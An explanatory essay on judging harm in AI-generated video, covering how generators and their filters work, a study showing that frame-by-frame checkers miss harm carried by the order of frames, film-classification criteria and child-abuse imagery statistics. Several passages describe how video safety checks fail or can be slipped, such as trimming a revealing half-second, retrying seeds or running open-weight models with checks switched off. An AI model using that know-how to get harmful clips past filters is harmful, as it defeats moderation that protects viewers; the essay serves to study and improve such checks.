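# Harm in AI-generated video: what motion and time add, and how to write rules and tests for it

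## How AI video is generated and where it is checked

AI-generated video is video that a machine-learning model makes from a written description, a picture or other material. The model is called a video generator, and the description someone gives it is called a prompt. People use these generators to make advertisements, serial dramas and jokes for friends. They also use them to put strangers into sexual scenes, fake endorsements by public figures and invent news footage. Whoever runs a generator, or a platform where its clips circulate, has to decide which clips are harmful, and can build on existing safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2's safety system adopted safeguards from the company's still-image products and added others specific to Sora 2.

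A video clip is a series of still pictures, called frames, shown quickly enough that viewers see movement. Most clips have a frame rate of 24 to 30 frames per second. At 24 frames per second, a 30-second clip has 720 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a check can sample one frame per second and score only 30 pictures to find out roughly what the clip shows. However, it could miss an image that appears for half a second between samples, and it would have little evidence of harm that depends on how one moment leads to the next.

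### From prompt to clip

A text-to-video generator works from a prompt alone, while an image-to-video generator also takes a starting picture and sets it in motion. The strongest generators of both kinds generally use diffusion or a close relative, flow matching. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models for robotics, explains how diffusion works.

Training starts with real clips. The developers add random noise to a clip in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains. If $x_{t-1}$ is the clip before a step, the clip after it is

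$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$, a small number, sets how much of it goes in at step $t$. A neural network then receives a noisy clip and the step number, and has to estimate the noise in the clip. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that is really there.

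To generate a clip, the program starts with a clip-sized block of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and these steps repeat until the clip is clean. The prompt guides every round. In one common method, the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. A starting picture can be another input, and the clip has to be consistent with it, usually by using it as the first frame.

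The starting noise depends on a random value called the seed. Changing the seed while keeping the prompt produces a different clip, so a tester who runs a prompt once sees only one of many possible results, and a user who fails can try again with a new seed. Chinese creators call these repeated attempts "drawing cards". 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October 2026 article on a Chinese business site, reports that a year earlier eight in ten generations were useless, and that some companies employed people just to keep generating clips and pick out the good ones. The article also cites a brokerage's estimate that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 produces a usable clip on the first attempt up to about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for the industry before it. This improvement presumably helps users with bad intentions as much as anyone else.

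Doing all this on raw pixels would take a lot of computation, since 720 frames in full high definition hold about 1.5 billion of them. Current generators compress the clip into a much smaller numerical code, remove the noise there, and unpack the result into frames at the end. The network that removes the noise is now typically a diffusion transformer, which relates each patch of the clip to patches elsewhere in the picture and at other moments. Mei and colleagues consider this flexibility important for keeping long videos coherent. In this design the frames take shape together, and halfway through all of them are still partly noise, so a safety check has no finished first frame to inspect while the rest are being generated.

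People used to add sound to AI video afterwards. DeepLearning.AI reported in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that Seedance 2.0 generates dialogue, effects and background noise at the same time as the picture. It also produces several shots, with the cuts between them, in one pass, so the output is more like a short edited film than a moving photograph. A person in the video can say something defamatory or fraudulent even if every frame shows only someone talking.

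### The generators of late 2026

gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), a summary of a November ranking, gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length and treats built-in sound as a baseline. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 in July. It makes 30 seconds of picture and sound in a single pass, and users can extend the result over several rounds into a video of some minutes, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, also reaches 30 seconds, in 4K resolution. Its competitor Vidu Q4 Preview stops at 16 seconds but is cheap: at the introductory price that 钛媒体 reported, from 0.09 yuan a second, the longest clip can cost less than one and a half yuan. Prices are not falling everywhere (ByteDance charges about half as much again for Seedance 2.5 as for its predecessor), but at the lower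 end a user can afford a great many seeds.

On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both video rankings on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous outputs, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of four other generators. In the week to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 ranked sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 ranked eighth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure which clip people prefer, not what a generator will refuse to make.

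Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are now nearly as good as the leading models. One of them, MiniMax H3, has ranked second for image-to-video without sound on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, scoring 1346 against 1365 for an earlier version of Google's model. On the usual scale for such scores, a 19-point gap means viewers would choose the leader's clip about 53 times in 100. A ban or filter at one company therefore does not stop people from making high-quality video, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a nearly equal model on their own.

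OpenAI has discontinued Sora, but the model still matters here because OpenAI published where it checked clips and how it measured the checks. The first Sora model appeared in February 2024. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced its successor on 30 September 2025, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects and a social app in which users could insert themselves into scenes. In March 2026 the company said it would shut all of it down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted how much computing power Sora used and quoted a spokesperson who said the research team would keep working on world simulation for robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

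### The request, the clip and the post

A company that runs a generator can use a prompt filter to check a request before any video is generated. Blocking a request at this stage also saves the cost of generation. The filter must handle more than text. A single request to Seedance 2.5 can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material, and an innocent holiday photograph may be the most important part of an abusive request.

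A request also only partly predicts what the clip will show. In the DoNews comparison, the prompts were scripts with timings. One asked for a fight in an office, with a volley of punches in the first five seconds, a slap in slow motion in the next five, and then a blow that throws the opponent over a desk. Wan 3.0 turned the slap into a punch. In Vidu's version, a pair of spectacles grew an extra arm in mid-air. In a separate test of a nine-step dance, Kling 4.0 left out one of the steps. These errors are harmless, but similar ones can matter for safety, because a generator can add unrequested violence or leave out violence the user asked for. The scripts also show that users now specify the order of events second by second, which a request for a still picture doesn't need to do.

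Developers can also check the finished clip before the user receives it. A frame checker scores frames one at a time and blocks the clip if any of them looks unsafe. A clip-level checker takes in many frames together and judges the whole. For Sora 2, OpenAI combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with what it called a reasoning monitor, a model trained to apply its content policies to text and pictures. The system scanned video frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), which OpenAI published a month before the product closed, describes checks "across multiple video frames". OpenAI did not give the number of frames in either document, or state whether the monitor compared them in order, which matters because some harm is visible only in the sequence. Descriptions and transcripts also lose information by turning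 part of the video back into text; a transcript, for example, does not record whose voice speaks the words.

A clip can also be checked when someone posts it. The platform can then consider the caption, the account that posted it and the likely audience, none of which is visible in the frames. OpenAI scanned everything in Sora's feed, applied stricter thresholds there than at creation, took reports from users and kept human reviewers for the most serious harms. Some of its feed rules make sense only for clips that other people will watch. For example, OpenAI's *Sora feed philosophy* lists "dangerous challenges likely to be imitated by minors" and low-quality engagement bait as content to keep out. The Sora feed was unusually easy to check because every clip in it came from OpenAI's own generator and had already passed two sets of checks. An ordinary platform receives clips from many sources.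 Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can switch off any checks on the request and the clip, so the platform may be the first party able to block a harmful clip.

### Policies, filters and evaluations

Policies, filters and evaluations are different things, though discussions of safety often confuse them. A policy states what is forbidden. Sora's, for instance, prohibited using another person's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) without that person's permission. A filter is a mechanism for stopping forbidden clips, such as the prompt filter and the checkers described above. An evaluation measures how often the system breaks the policy despite the filters. Any one of these can be at fault while the others are sound. A filter may correctly enforce a policy that nobody thought to extend to video, and an evaluation may produce an excellent score because its test set contains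 no clips of the kind the filters miss.

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful clips that it catches, and the false block rate is the share of harmless clips that it wrongly stops. If a filter is tested on 1,000 clips, 100 of them harmful, and stops 90 of the harmful clips and 27 of the 900 harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its false block rate is 3%. Both numbers are needed, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but a false block rate of 100%. OpenAI reported recall for Sora 2 as "not_unsafe" and the share of harmless clips that get through as "not_overrefuse". Its not_overrefuse score of 97.00% for violence and gore corresponds to a false block rate of 3%.

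How testers choose the clips affects what we can conclude from the results. OpenAI took thousands of prompts from people it had asked to attack the system, ran them through a version of the model that complies with any request, graded the results and then tried its filters on them. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but harmful material is far more common in such a set than in ordinary use. If only 100 of 100,000 clips were harmful, the imaginary filter above, with the same recall and false block rate, would catch 90 harmful clips and block 2,997 harmless ones, or about 33 for every correct block.

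These concepts all apply beyond video. According to *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI checks the input and output of its still-image generator in the same way, and a frame that shows a sexual act is a sexual image whether it appears alone or in a video. But OpenAI also wrote that it had made its policies stricter for Sora than for images because of the greater realism and the addition of motion and sound. Which harms do rules and tests made for text or still images already cover, and which do they miss?

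## How to test whether the harm lies in the motion

A reviewer can learn what makes a clip harmful by showing people the same material in other forms. If people object just as strongly to a single frame, rules and checks made for still pictures should be enough. If they object to the clip but not to the same frames in a different order, the harm lies in the sequence, and a check that scores frames one at a time cannot detect it.

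A test of whether the harm lies in the motion has to keep the content fixed while changing the form. Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion Elicitation*, asked 144 students to rate their feelings after six seconds of one photograph, three photographs in a row, or a film clip. They expected the clips to be at least as powerful as the photographs, but the clips were less arousing. However, the photographs came from a standard collection that psychologists use, and the clips came from films such as *Gladiator* and *Bridget Jones's Diary*, so the difference may have had nothing to do with motion. *An embodiment of the cinematographer* summarises several experiments in which viewers saw still and moving versions of the same footage. The moving versions were more arousing, both in the viewers' own ratings and in physical measures such as skin conductance, whether the scene was pleasant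 or not. Arousal is different from harm, but the best way to test for either is to compare a clip with other versions of itself.

### Six versions of one clip

Suppose a generator makes a silent ten-second clip. A woman at a bar puts down her glass and turns to wave to a friend. The man next to her holds his closed hand over the glass. Then his hand lies open and empty on the bar. She turns back and drinks. Most viewers will conclude that he has drugged her, although each moment alone could come from a pleasant evening out.

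The test shows which part of the clip leads people to their conclusion. The tester makes up to six versions and asks the same question about each, such as how strongly it shows someone drugging another person. The test doesn't determine whether a platform should allow the clip, which could be part of a campaign against drink spiking.

| Version | What it keeps | What people would make of the drink clip |
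|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The words people speak | Nothing, as nobody speaks |
| One frame | How things look at one moment | A hand near a glass |
| Stills in order | Appearance and order | He puts something in her drink |
| Shuffled clip | Every frame, without the order | Two people and a glass, in a jumble |
| Reversed clip | Every frame and smooth movement, in the opposite direction | She drinks, and then he picks something out of her glass |
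| Full clip | Everything | He puts something in her drink |

A tester can also try a written description of the picture, but the result depends heavily on the wording. "A couple have a drink at a bar" is accurate and harmless, while "he drops something into her glass while she looks away, and she drinks it" conveys the clip's full meaning. If people object to the fuller description as much as to the video, a rule written for text probably covers the video too. Getting an accurate description from the picture is still difficult, which matters for any system that scans descriptions, as Sora 2's did.

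The tester should pick the worst-looking frame as the single frame. A frame checker blocks a clip if any frame fails, so a random frame will usually make the clip look less harmful than a thorough frame check would.

Reducing a clip to one frame removes the order, but it also removes nearly all of the pictures, and either loss could lower the ratings. For this reason, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) shuffled frames in *Only Time Can Tell* to find out which everyday actions people can recognise without order. But shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and viewers try to join unrelated frames into movements that never happened. The researchers therefore showed the frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, keeping the other half black, so that viewers saw something like a slide show. Testers should also check a shuffled clip for flashing before anyone watches it,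 because jumping between light and dark frames can create a hazard that the original didn't have.

Reversing a clip keeps each frame next to the same neighbours, so the movement stays smooth and easy to follow. If people object much less to the reversed clip, confusion about what is happening is unlikely to be the reason.

Different people should rate each version, since someone who has watched the clip in order will read its meaning into the stills. The tester also needs harmless clips from the same generator, to measure how often raters object to harmless video. Playback speed should stay the same throughout because it may affect ratings, though the evidence is mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched high-impact tackles in slow motion chose harsher punishments, and it cites earlier work in which slow motion made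 a violent act look more deliberate. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* reports no significant effect on how intentional an action looked to elite officials, and leaves open whether less experienced viewers are also unaffected.

### Seeing what no frame shows

The drink clip may contain no frame in which something falls from the man's hand, even though viewers may remember seeing one.

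Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, filmed people kicking, throwing and hitting things, and cut out the moment of contact or release, a little over a third of a second on average. Viewers then looked at still pictures and said which ones had appeared in the video. They wrongly recognised the missing moment 74% of the time when the footage went on to show the ball in flight, and 47% of the time when the same segments ran in reverse order. In a repeat with new videos, the rates were 55% and 27%.

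The effect doesn't depend on familiar sports. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* (Kominsky, Baker and colleagues, 2020) showed 206 online participants animations of unfamiliar contraptions launching a ball. People wrongly recognised the unseen launch 71.3% of the time if the next shot showed its result, and 38.2% of the time if it showed something unrelated. Warning people doesn't remove the effect either. *Filling the gap despite full attention* (Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff, 2019) told participants that half of their football clips lacked the moment of contact and asked them to watch for it. They were still more likely to report seeing a missing contact if the ball then flew off. A blank screen or an irrelevant scene after the cut did not have this effect, so viewers seem to work backwards from the consequence to the cause.

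These experiments used harmless clips, and a sizeable share of viewers made the mistake even when nothing suggested the missing moment. Still, the results suggest that trimming a clip may not make it safe. If the half-second in which a tablet drops into the glass were deleted, the clip would pass a frame checker, but many viewers would probably still believe they had seen the tablet drop.

### Why a checker that ignores order must treat a clip and its shuffle alike

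Write a clip as $V = [f_1, \ldots, f_T]$, where each $f_t$ is a frame. Let $h(V)$ be how harmful people find the clip when they watch it, from 0 to 1, and let $\theta$ be the level above which it counts as harmful. If $\pi$ is a rearrangement of the frames, $V_\pi$ is the clip that results. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, call harm order-dependent if some rearrangement changes $h$ at all. This is very broad, since scrambling almost any clip will shift people's ratings a little. A stricter condition, which the authors use for their main conclusion, makes a better definition. Harm is order-dependent if, for some $\pi$,

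$$h(V) > \theta \ge h(V_\pi),$$

so that the harm is present when people see the frames in order and absent when they see the same frames rearranged. One such rearrangement is enough. Swapping two neighbouring frames of the drink clip would make no difference, but reversing the clip would.

Now take a frame checker that gives each frame a score $s(f_t)$ and blocks the clip if the highest score is above some threshold:

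$$b(V) = \max_{t}\, s(f_t).$$

Suppose the five moments of the drink clip score 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.04. The highest score is 0.20 whether the frames run forwards, backwards or in any other order. So $b(V_\pi) = b(V)$ for every $\pi$, and the checker has to block both the original and the reordered clip or pass both. The same is true of a checker that uses the whole clip but first merges the frames in a way that ignores their order, such as averaging. The average here is 0.082 in any order. *RESUME* (2026), a paper on efficient video models, makes the same argument about reversed clips and reports that reversing a clip changed the merged score by 0.0000 with two different models.

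If the clip is harmful and its shuffled version is not, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Neither moving the threshold nor scoring individual frames more accurately would fix this.

The proof covers only checkers that process every frame and don't record the frames' positions. A checker that samples eight frames may pick different ones after a shuffle and reach a different verdict, but only because the sample changed. A model that records each frame's position could use the order, and testing can show whether it does.

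A shuffled clip stands in for innocent clips with similar frames, so it matters whether a checker blocks it, even though nobody uploads shuffled clips. A video of a man picking a fly out of a friend's drink also contains a hand over a glass, an open hand and a woman drinking, and a frame checker strict enough to block the drugging video would block that one too. How many innocent clips the checker would block depends on how often such frames appear in them, which has to be measured rather than proved. Hands and glasses are common, but for a rarer combination of images, a checker that ignores order might work well enough.

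### What people objected to in each version

The proof doesn't show whether real generated clips behave like this. To find out, Cao and colleagues showed people 61 AI-generated test clips and 64 harmless controls, all made with the same generator and settings. A judge model (an AI model that scores whether a clip is harmful) had rated each test clip harmful, but a frame checker that looked at eight frames had passed it. The test clips covered accidents, hazards and self-harm. Each clip lasted about four seconds and had 97 frames. The researchers prepared five versions of every clip: the video in order, the video with its frames randomly shuffled, the video in reverse, eight stills in order, and a single frame. They didn't try a written version.

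The researchers recruited adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After they excluded anyone who missed an attention check, 110 people remained, 22 for each version. No one saw the same clip twice. Each person rated 18 test clips and 15 controls from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the harm in question, and a rating above 50 counted as a decision to block. The researchers discarded ratings that took less than ten seconds. This left 3,555 ratings, including about six or seven per test clip in each version.

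| What people saw | Test clips blocked | Harmless controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The shuffled video contains the same frames as the ordered one, but people blocked it less than a quarter as often. The majority verdict on the two versions differed for 37 of the 61 clips, and for 35 of those the majority wanted to block only the ordered version. Shuffled clips are hard to follow, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because people blocked the reversed clips even less often, and those are easy to follow.

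In the table, a single frame gets 9.8%, and all the frames without their order get only 16.0%. Just eight frames in order get 59.8%, and the full video, with its smooth motion, adds another 11 points. Most of the harm in these clips seems to come from the order of the frames, so a storyboard or comic strip with the same pictures would share much of it.

This weakens the case for treating video as a special medium. A rule against content that shows people how to drug someone's drink can use the same wording for a comic strip and a clip, and text filters already process words in order. But checking pictures one at a time doesn't work for either the strip or the clip, because the harm can depend on the sequence.

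The 11-point difference between stills and video is also much less certain than the 55-point difference between ordered and shuffled video. With 22 people per version, the result depends partly on who happened to be in each group. If individual block rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two groups of this size would typically differ by about six points by chance alone. However, the groups were about equally lenient towards the harmless controls, which suggests they weren't very different.

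Smooth motion probably matters more for some other acts. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) reviews experiments with simple moving shapes. Viewers see a push when one shape touches another and the second immediately moves off, but the impression disappears if the delay is longer than 140 milliseconds. Eight stills from a four-second clip are more than half a second apart, so they can't show such a delay. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described two triangles and a disc as aggressive, shy or intimidating purely because of how they moved. A storyboard might therefore fail to distinguish a shove from a stumble, or a playful chase from a threatening one.

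### How far the result reaches

The judge model had picked these clips because they looked harmful in order, and the frame checker had found nothing wrong with the frames it sampled. The selection therefore partly explains a high figure for the ordered video and a low one for single frames. The shuffled and reversed figures are better evidence, because the clips did not have to look harmless when shuffled or reversed to be selected. But we cannot use the table to estimate the share of all harmful clips in which the harm depends on order.

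Even within this set, many clips did not need a check that takes the order of frames into account. Only 29 of the 61 clips passed the frame checker on all 97 frames. The other 32 had at least one frame that would have failed if the checker had looked at it. People blocked single frames from the 29 clips 5.4% of the time, hardly more often than frames from harmless controls, and those from the other 32 clips 13.7% of the time. Raters saw only one frame from each clip, so they may also have missed a worse one.

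The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Raters got the same description of the harm as the judge model, and for most of the clips this was "an unsafe action/theme that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames". By definition, a single frame cannot show that, so a careful rater would have given it a low score whatever was in it. This explains the scores for the reversed clips less well, because those clips do have a sequence. Even so, a repeat of the study should ask about the act itself in plain words.

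The clips came from LTX-Video, an open model, at a resolution of 704 by 480. Current generators make much longer clips, with sound and cuts, and it is hard to say which way this would change the results. A longer clip has more room for a story that only makes sense in order, but it is also more likely to contain a single frame or line of dialogue that reveals the harm. The raters were ordinary online workers. Trained moderators might infer more from a set of stills, or be stricter about what counts as harmful.

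There is better evidence on how often order matters for everyday actions, and it favours existing checks. Of 574 kinds of action in two large video collections, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found only 50, or about 9%, that people could name when the frames were in order but often couldn't when they were shuffled. Yawning and sneezing became hard to tell apart, as did different styles of skiing. The study counted only actions for which accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points in one collection and 60 in the other, so shuffling may have made some of the others harder to recognise too. Still, people could usually recognise an action from the objects and the setting. The same is presumably true of most violent and sexual acts, such as a beating.

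Many models are bad at this task, which is a problem for testers who want to use a judge model because they can't afford human raters. Cao and colleagues' judge called 54% of the shuffled test clips harmful, while a majority of human raters did so for only 11%. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut clips into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in its place. Human raters always preferred the motion in the original. The best of nine reward models, which score clips to train video generators, chose correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

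Video models seem to have trouble with order specifically. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a video model could tell right events from wrong ones more than 90% of the time. It was right 64% of the time when asked which of two events came first, and 52% of the time when judging separate statements about their order. So if a judge model gives a clip and its shuffle the same score, either the harm doesn't depend on order or the model can't detect order. Training can make models rely more on order. In *ORDO* (2026), models trained to use order lost 24 to 30 points of accuracy on a motion test when the frames were shuffled or reversed, compared with about 9 points for the original models. Before relying on any judge model, a tester should check that it can tell harmless clips from their shuffles.

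### Four groups of harm

Harms in video fall into four groups, depending on what it takes to convey them. A single clip can belong to several.

Some harm is visible in one frame, such as a sexual act, an open wound or a hate symbol. People will object to every version that includes the frame, and rules and checks made for images apply as long as the checker looks at enough frames. This group includes some harm that people describe as temporal. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "temporally emergent risk" for an innocent-looking prompt that leads to harmful video, and safety benchmarks have similar categories. The paper's example is a request for two men arguing in a car park, which the generator may turn into a fight. The prompt gives little warning and the harm comes late, but once a punch lands, a frame shows it, whereas the drink clip need not contain such a frame.

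If the harm comes from the order of events, it remains when the clip is shown as a series of stills in order, and disappears when the clip is shuffled or reversed. Existing rules can often cover this kind of harm, since text and comic strips also have an order, but a checker that looks at each frame separately can't enforce them without also blocking harmless clips made of similar frames.

Shuffling the frames is not very informative when the harm depends on a sustained likeness or technique. A famous face is recognisable in any frame, so rules about pictures of real people already apply to it. Video adds a person who seems to move and speak as themselves for long enough to be believable. With a dangerous technique, it adds movements that a viewer can copy. For a likeness, a tester could compare a photograph and a written quotation with a short clip and a longer one, with and without sound.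 For a technique, they could compare a demonstration with captioned stills of the same steps.

The last group is harm caused by the picture signal itself. Flashing light can trigger a seizure in a susceptible viewer whatever the clip depicts, and neither a description nor a single frame will reproduce the effect. Showing the clip to raters could injure one of them, so the tester has to measure how brightness and colour change from frame to frame.

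## Judging depicted acts: violence, sex, cruelty and self-harm

A single frame often shows that a clip contains violence or sex, but judging how serious the act is, or whether it is wrong at all, usually takes more. A frame of a fist against a jaw could come from a mugging, a title fight or a stunt rehearsal.

### What a still leaves open

A frame of two men gripping one knife doesn't show who drew it. If the clip opens with the older man drawing the knife, and the younger man then twists it out of his hand, the younger man is defending himself. Viewers may take him for the attacker if the clip starts two seconds later, after the knife is drawn. A reviewer has to see how an act begins, and a short generated clip may leave the beginning out.

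Consent and resistance also take time to show. A judo player who can't escape a choke taps the opponent, who then lets go. If the opponent ignores the tap and keeps choking, the clip shows an assault, but a frame from just before the tap looks the same in both cases. In a still from a sexual scene, a hand on someone's shoulder may be pulling them closer or pushing them away. The characters in a wholly invented clip don't exist and can't consent, so the reviewer has to judge whether they appear willing. If a character looks like an identifiable adult, a sexual clip can wrong that person even if the character seems willing.

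Duration matters because a long attack is usually crueller than a short one. At 24 frames per second, a half-second kick fills 12 frames and a 20-second beating fills 480, but a frame checker may give both clips the same score. Even a simple checker can measure duration by counting the frames that look violent, since it doesn't need to know their order. Repetition is harder to measure because ten seconds of violent frames could show one long struggle between equals or ten separate kicks at someone who has stopped moving, and a checker needs the order of the frames to distinguish them.

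What happens after an act can make its depiction more or less harmful. A character in a comedy who falls down the stairs and gets up complaining has had a mild accident. If he lies still while his friends laugh, the scene looks cruel. A clip of self-harm that ends with the person calm and relieved presents injury as a solution to distress, but one that ends with a friend sitting beside them and phoning for help does not.

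Two clips can also depict the same events and differ in how much they dwell on suffering. One might show a blow from across the street, then cut to an ambulance. The other might move in on the victim's face, slow down and repeat the blow from a second angle. A clip can dwell on someone's pain through sound alone, while the picture shows only a closed door.

These details can make a clip much less objectionable than its worst frame suggests. An incision looks like a stabbing until the surgeon closes it. Someone who drags a drowning child out of the water by the hair is hurting the child, but nobody would want a filter to block the rescue. Boxers hit each other hard, but under rules both have accepted and with a referee who can stop the fight.

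Broadcasters show graphic news footage because it informs the public about something that happened. That justification doesn't apply to an invented clip in the style of a news report, which is closer to drama, or to deception if someone presents it as real. Some objections to filmed footage don't apply to generated video either. British law prohibits showing a film if its makers organised a scene that involved real cruelty to an animal. No animal suffers in the making of a generated dog fight, so a rule against it has to rest on what the clip shows and how it may affect viewers.

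### What film classifiers weigh

Film classifiers have the longest experience of judging acts like these. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has rated films for more than a century and also classifies videos under the *Video Recordings Act 1984*. The Act defines a video work as a series of images "shown as a moving picture", with or without sound. Parliament wrote it for recordings on discs, tapes and other storage devices, so operators of online generators can use it as a model, but it doesn't bind them.

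The most useful part of the Act is section 4A, which Parliament added in 1994 through *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos* of a wider criminal justice law. It requires the classifier to pay special regard to any harm a video may cause to potential viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. The harm has to come from "the manner in which the work deals with" one of five matters: criminal behaviour, illegal drugs, violent behaviour or incidents, horrific behaviour or incidents, and human sexual activity. The classifier therefore has to consider how a video treats a murder, rather than count the murder against it automatically. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, the Board already considered such things, and the new law clarified them and added a specific test of harm.

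The Act also shows the risk of exempting a whole genre. A video about sport, religion or music, or one designed to educate, normally needs no classification. Under amendments from 2014, it loses that exemption if it depicts violence that is more than mild, the immediate aftermath of violence, suicide or self-harm, or force associated with sexual activity. It also loses the exemption if it depicts a dangerous activity that people could easily copy, unless it shows the danger and doesn't promote the activity.

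The BBFC turns these principles into age ratings through its guidelines, and its *A Guide to Violence* describes what each rating allows. At U, the rating for all ages, violence should be very mild and justified by its context, such as comedy or animation, and any detail of injury should be brief. Films rated 12A can contain moderate violence if they don't dwell on the detail. Films rated 15 can contain strong violence, but without a "sustained focus" on pain or injury. The rating therefore depends partly on how long the film dwells on suffering, which can't be judged from a single frame. Under the guidelines, it also counts against a film if heroes inflict pain, if characters enjoy someone's humiliation, or if violence looks like a normal way to solve problems.

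At 18 the Board mostly lets adults choose for themselves, but the BBFC's *A Guide to Sexual Violence* explains that the Board may still intervene over scenes that make sexual violence look appealing, suggest that victims enjoy it or invite viewers to imagine taking part. Whether a scene does any of these depends on how it develops and whose point of view it takes. The guide also discusses *Sound of Freedom*, a film about child trafficking that implies sexual violence rather than showing it. The distributor asked for a 12A, but the Board gave it a 15. A checker that looked only for explicit frames would have found little to justify the higher rating.

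These standards reflect what the public accepts at least as much as what harms people. The BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you* explains that the Board consults the public every four to five years. It heard from 12,000 people for the latest revision, which came into force on 1 May 2024. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024) reports that people had become more worried about violence at every rating, though they broadly supported how the Board classified it. A platform could run a similar consultation, but the answers wouldn't establish that a clip causes injury.

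A film classifier who watches a whole film can judge whether a brutal scene serves the story, but a 15-second generated clip may have no story. The classifier can also choose between several ratings. If a generator can only allow or block a clip, its rules have to reduce those finer judgements to two outcomes, so a rule writer who borrows the BBFC's criteria should consider borrowing age limits too.

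The BBFC has started to use AI for part of its work. It describes a tool that flags violence, nudity and language in a title, after which its compliance officers decide on the rating. This division of labour is sensible because software can find the scenes that need attention and people can judge how each scene treats its subject.

### Sexual images of children

This weighing does not apply to sexual images of children, so a reviewer doesn't have to consider whether the story justifies them or how the clip ends. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats an AI image as a photograph if people cannot distinguish it from one, and that separate provisions make such images illegal when they are obviously drawings or computer graphics.

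The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, assessed 3,443 realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Analysts put 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe of three categories, which covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. They put 23% of the 4,586 AI stills assessed that year in Category A.

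| Share in Category A, 2025 | AI-generated | Not AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 65% | 43% |
| Stills | 23% | 15% |

Category A is nearly three times as common in AI videos as in AI stills, but the ratio is almost the same for material made without AI, so the difference between videos and stills doesn't seem to come from AI. AI material is about one and a half times as likely as other material to be in Category A, whether it is video or stills. A video can move through several acts, so if analysts grade it by the worst of them, it has more chances than a still to reach the top category. The acts that define the category are generally visible in a single frame. These figures are a strong reason to check every part of a clip, but they don't show that video needs a different rule.

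The rise from 13 to 3,443 is harder to interpret. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that the total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that many more open-source video models became available in 2025, and that analysts had the impression offenders were moving from stills to video. The counts fit that impression. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 AI images and videos implies about 7,000 stills in 2024, so stills fell by roughly a third as videos rose.

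The fall in stills did not last. According to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, already well above the total for 2025. These figures cover stills only, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), so they don't show whether the number of videos has kept growing.

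### Whether film deserves stricter rules than print

People have long suspected that moving pictures do more harm than print. Maine banned the showing of prizefight films in 1897, and other American states and cities later created boards that had to approve a film before anyone could show it. A film distributor challenged Ohio's board, and in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) all nine justices of the US Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that the free speech protection in Ohio's constitution did not cover films. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that showing films was "a business, pure and simple". He also thought that the attractiveness of films gave them a greater power for evil.

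The Court reversed its position 37 years later. New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, Roberto Rossellini's film about a peasant woman who believes that Saint Joseph is the father of her child, because officials considered it sacrilegious. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Court held that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects films, even though they are made for profit, as it protects books and newspapers sold for profit. The Court said that a greater capacity for evil, if films had one, might affect how far a state could control them, but wouldn't justify giving a censor almost unlimited discretion.

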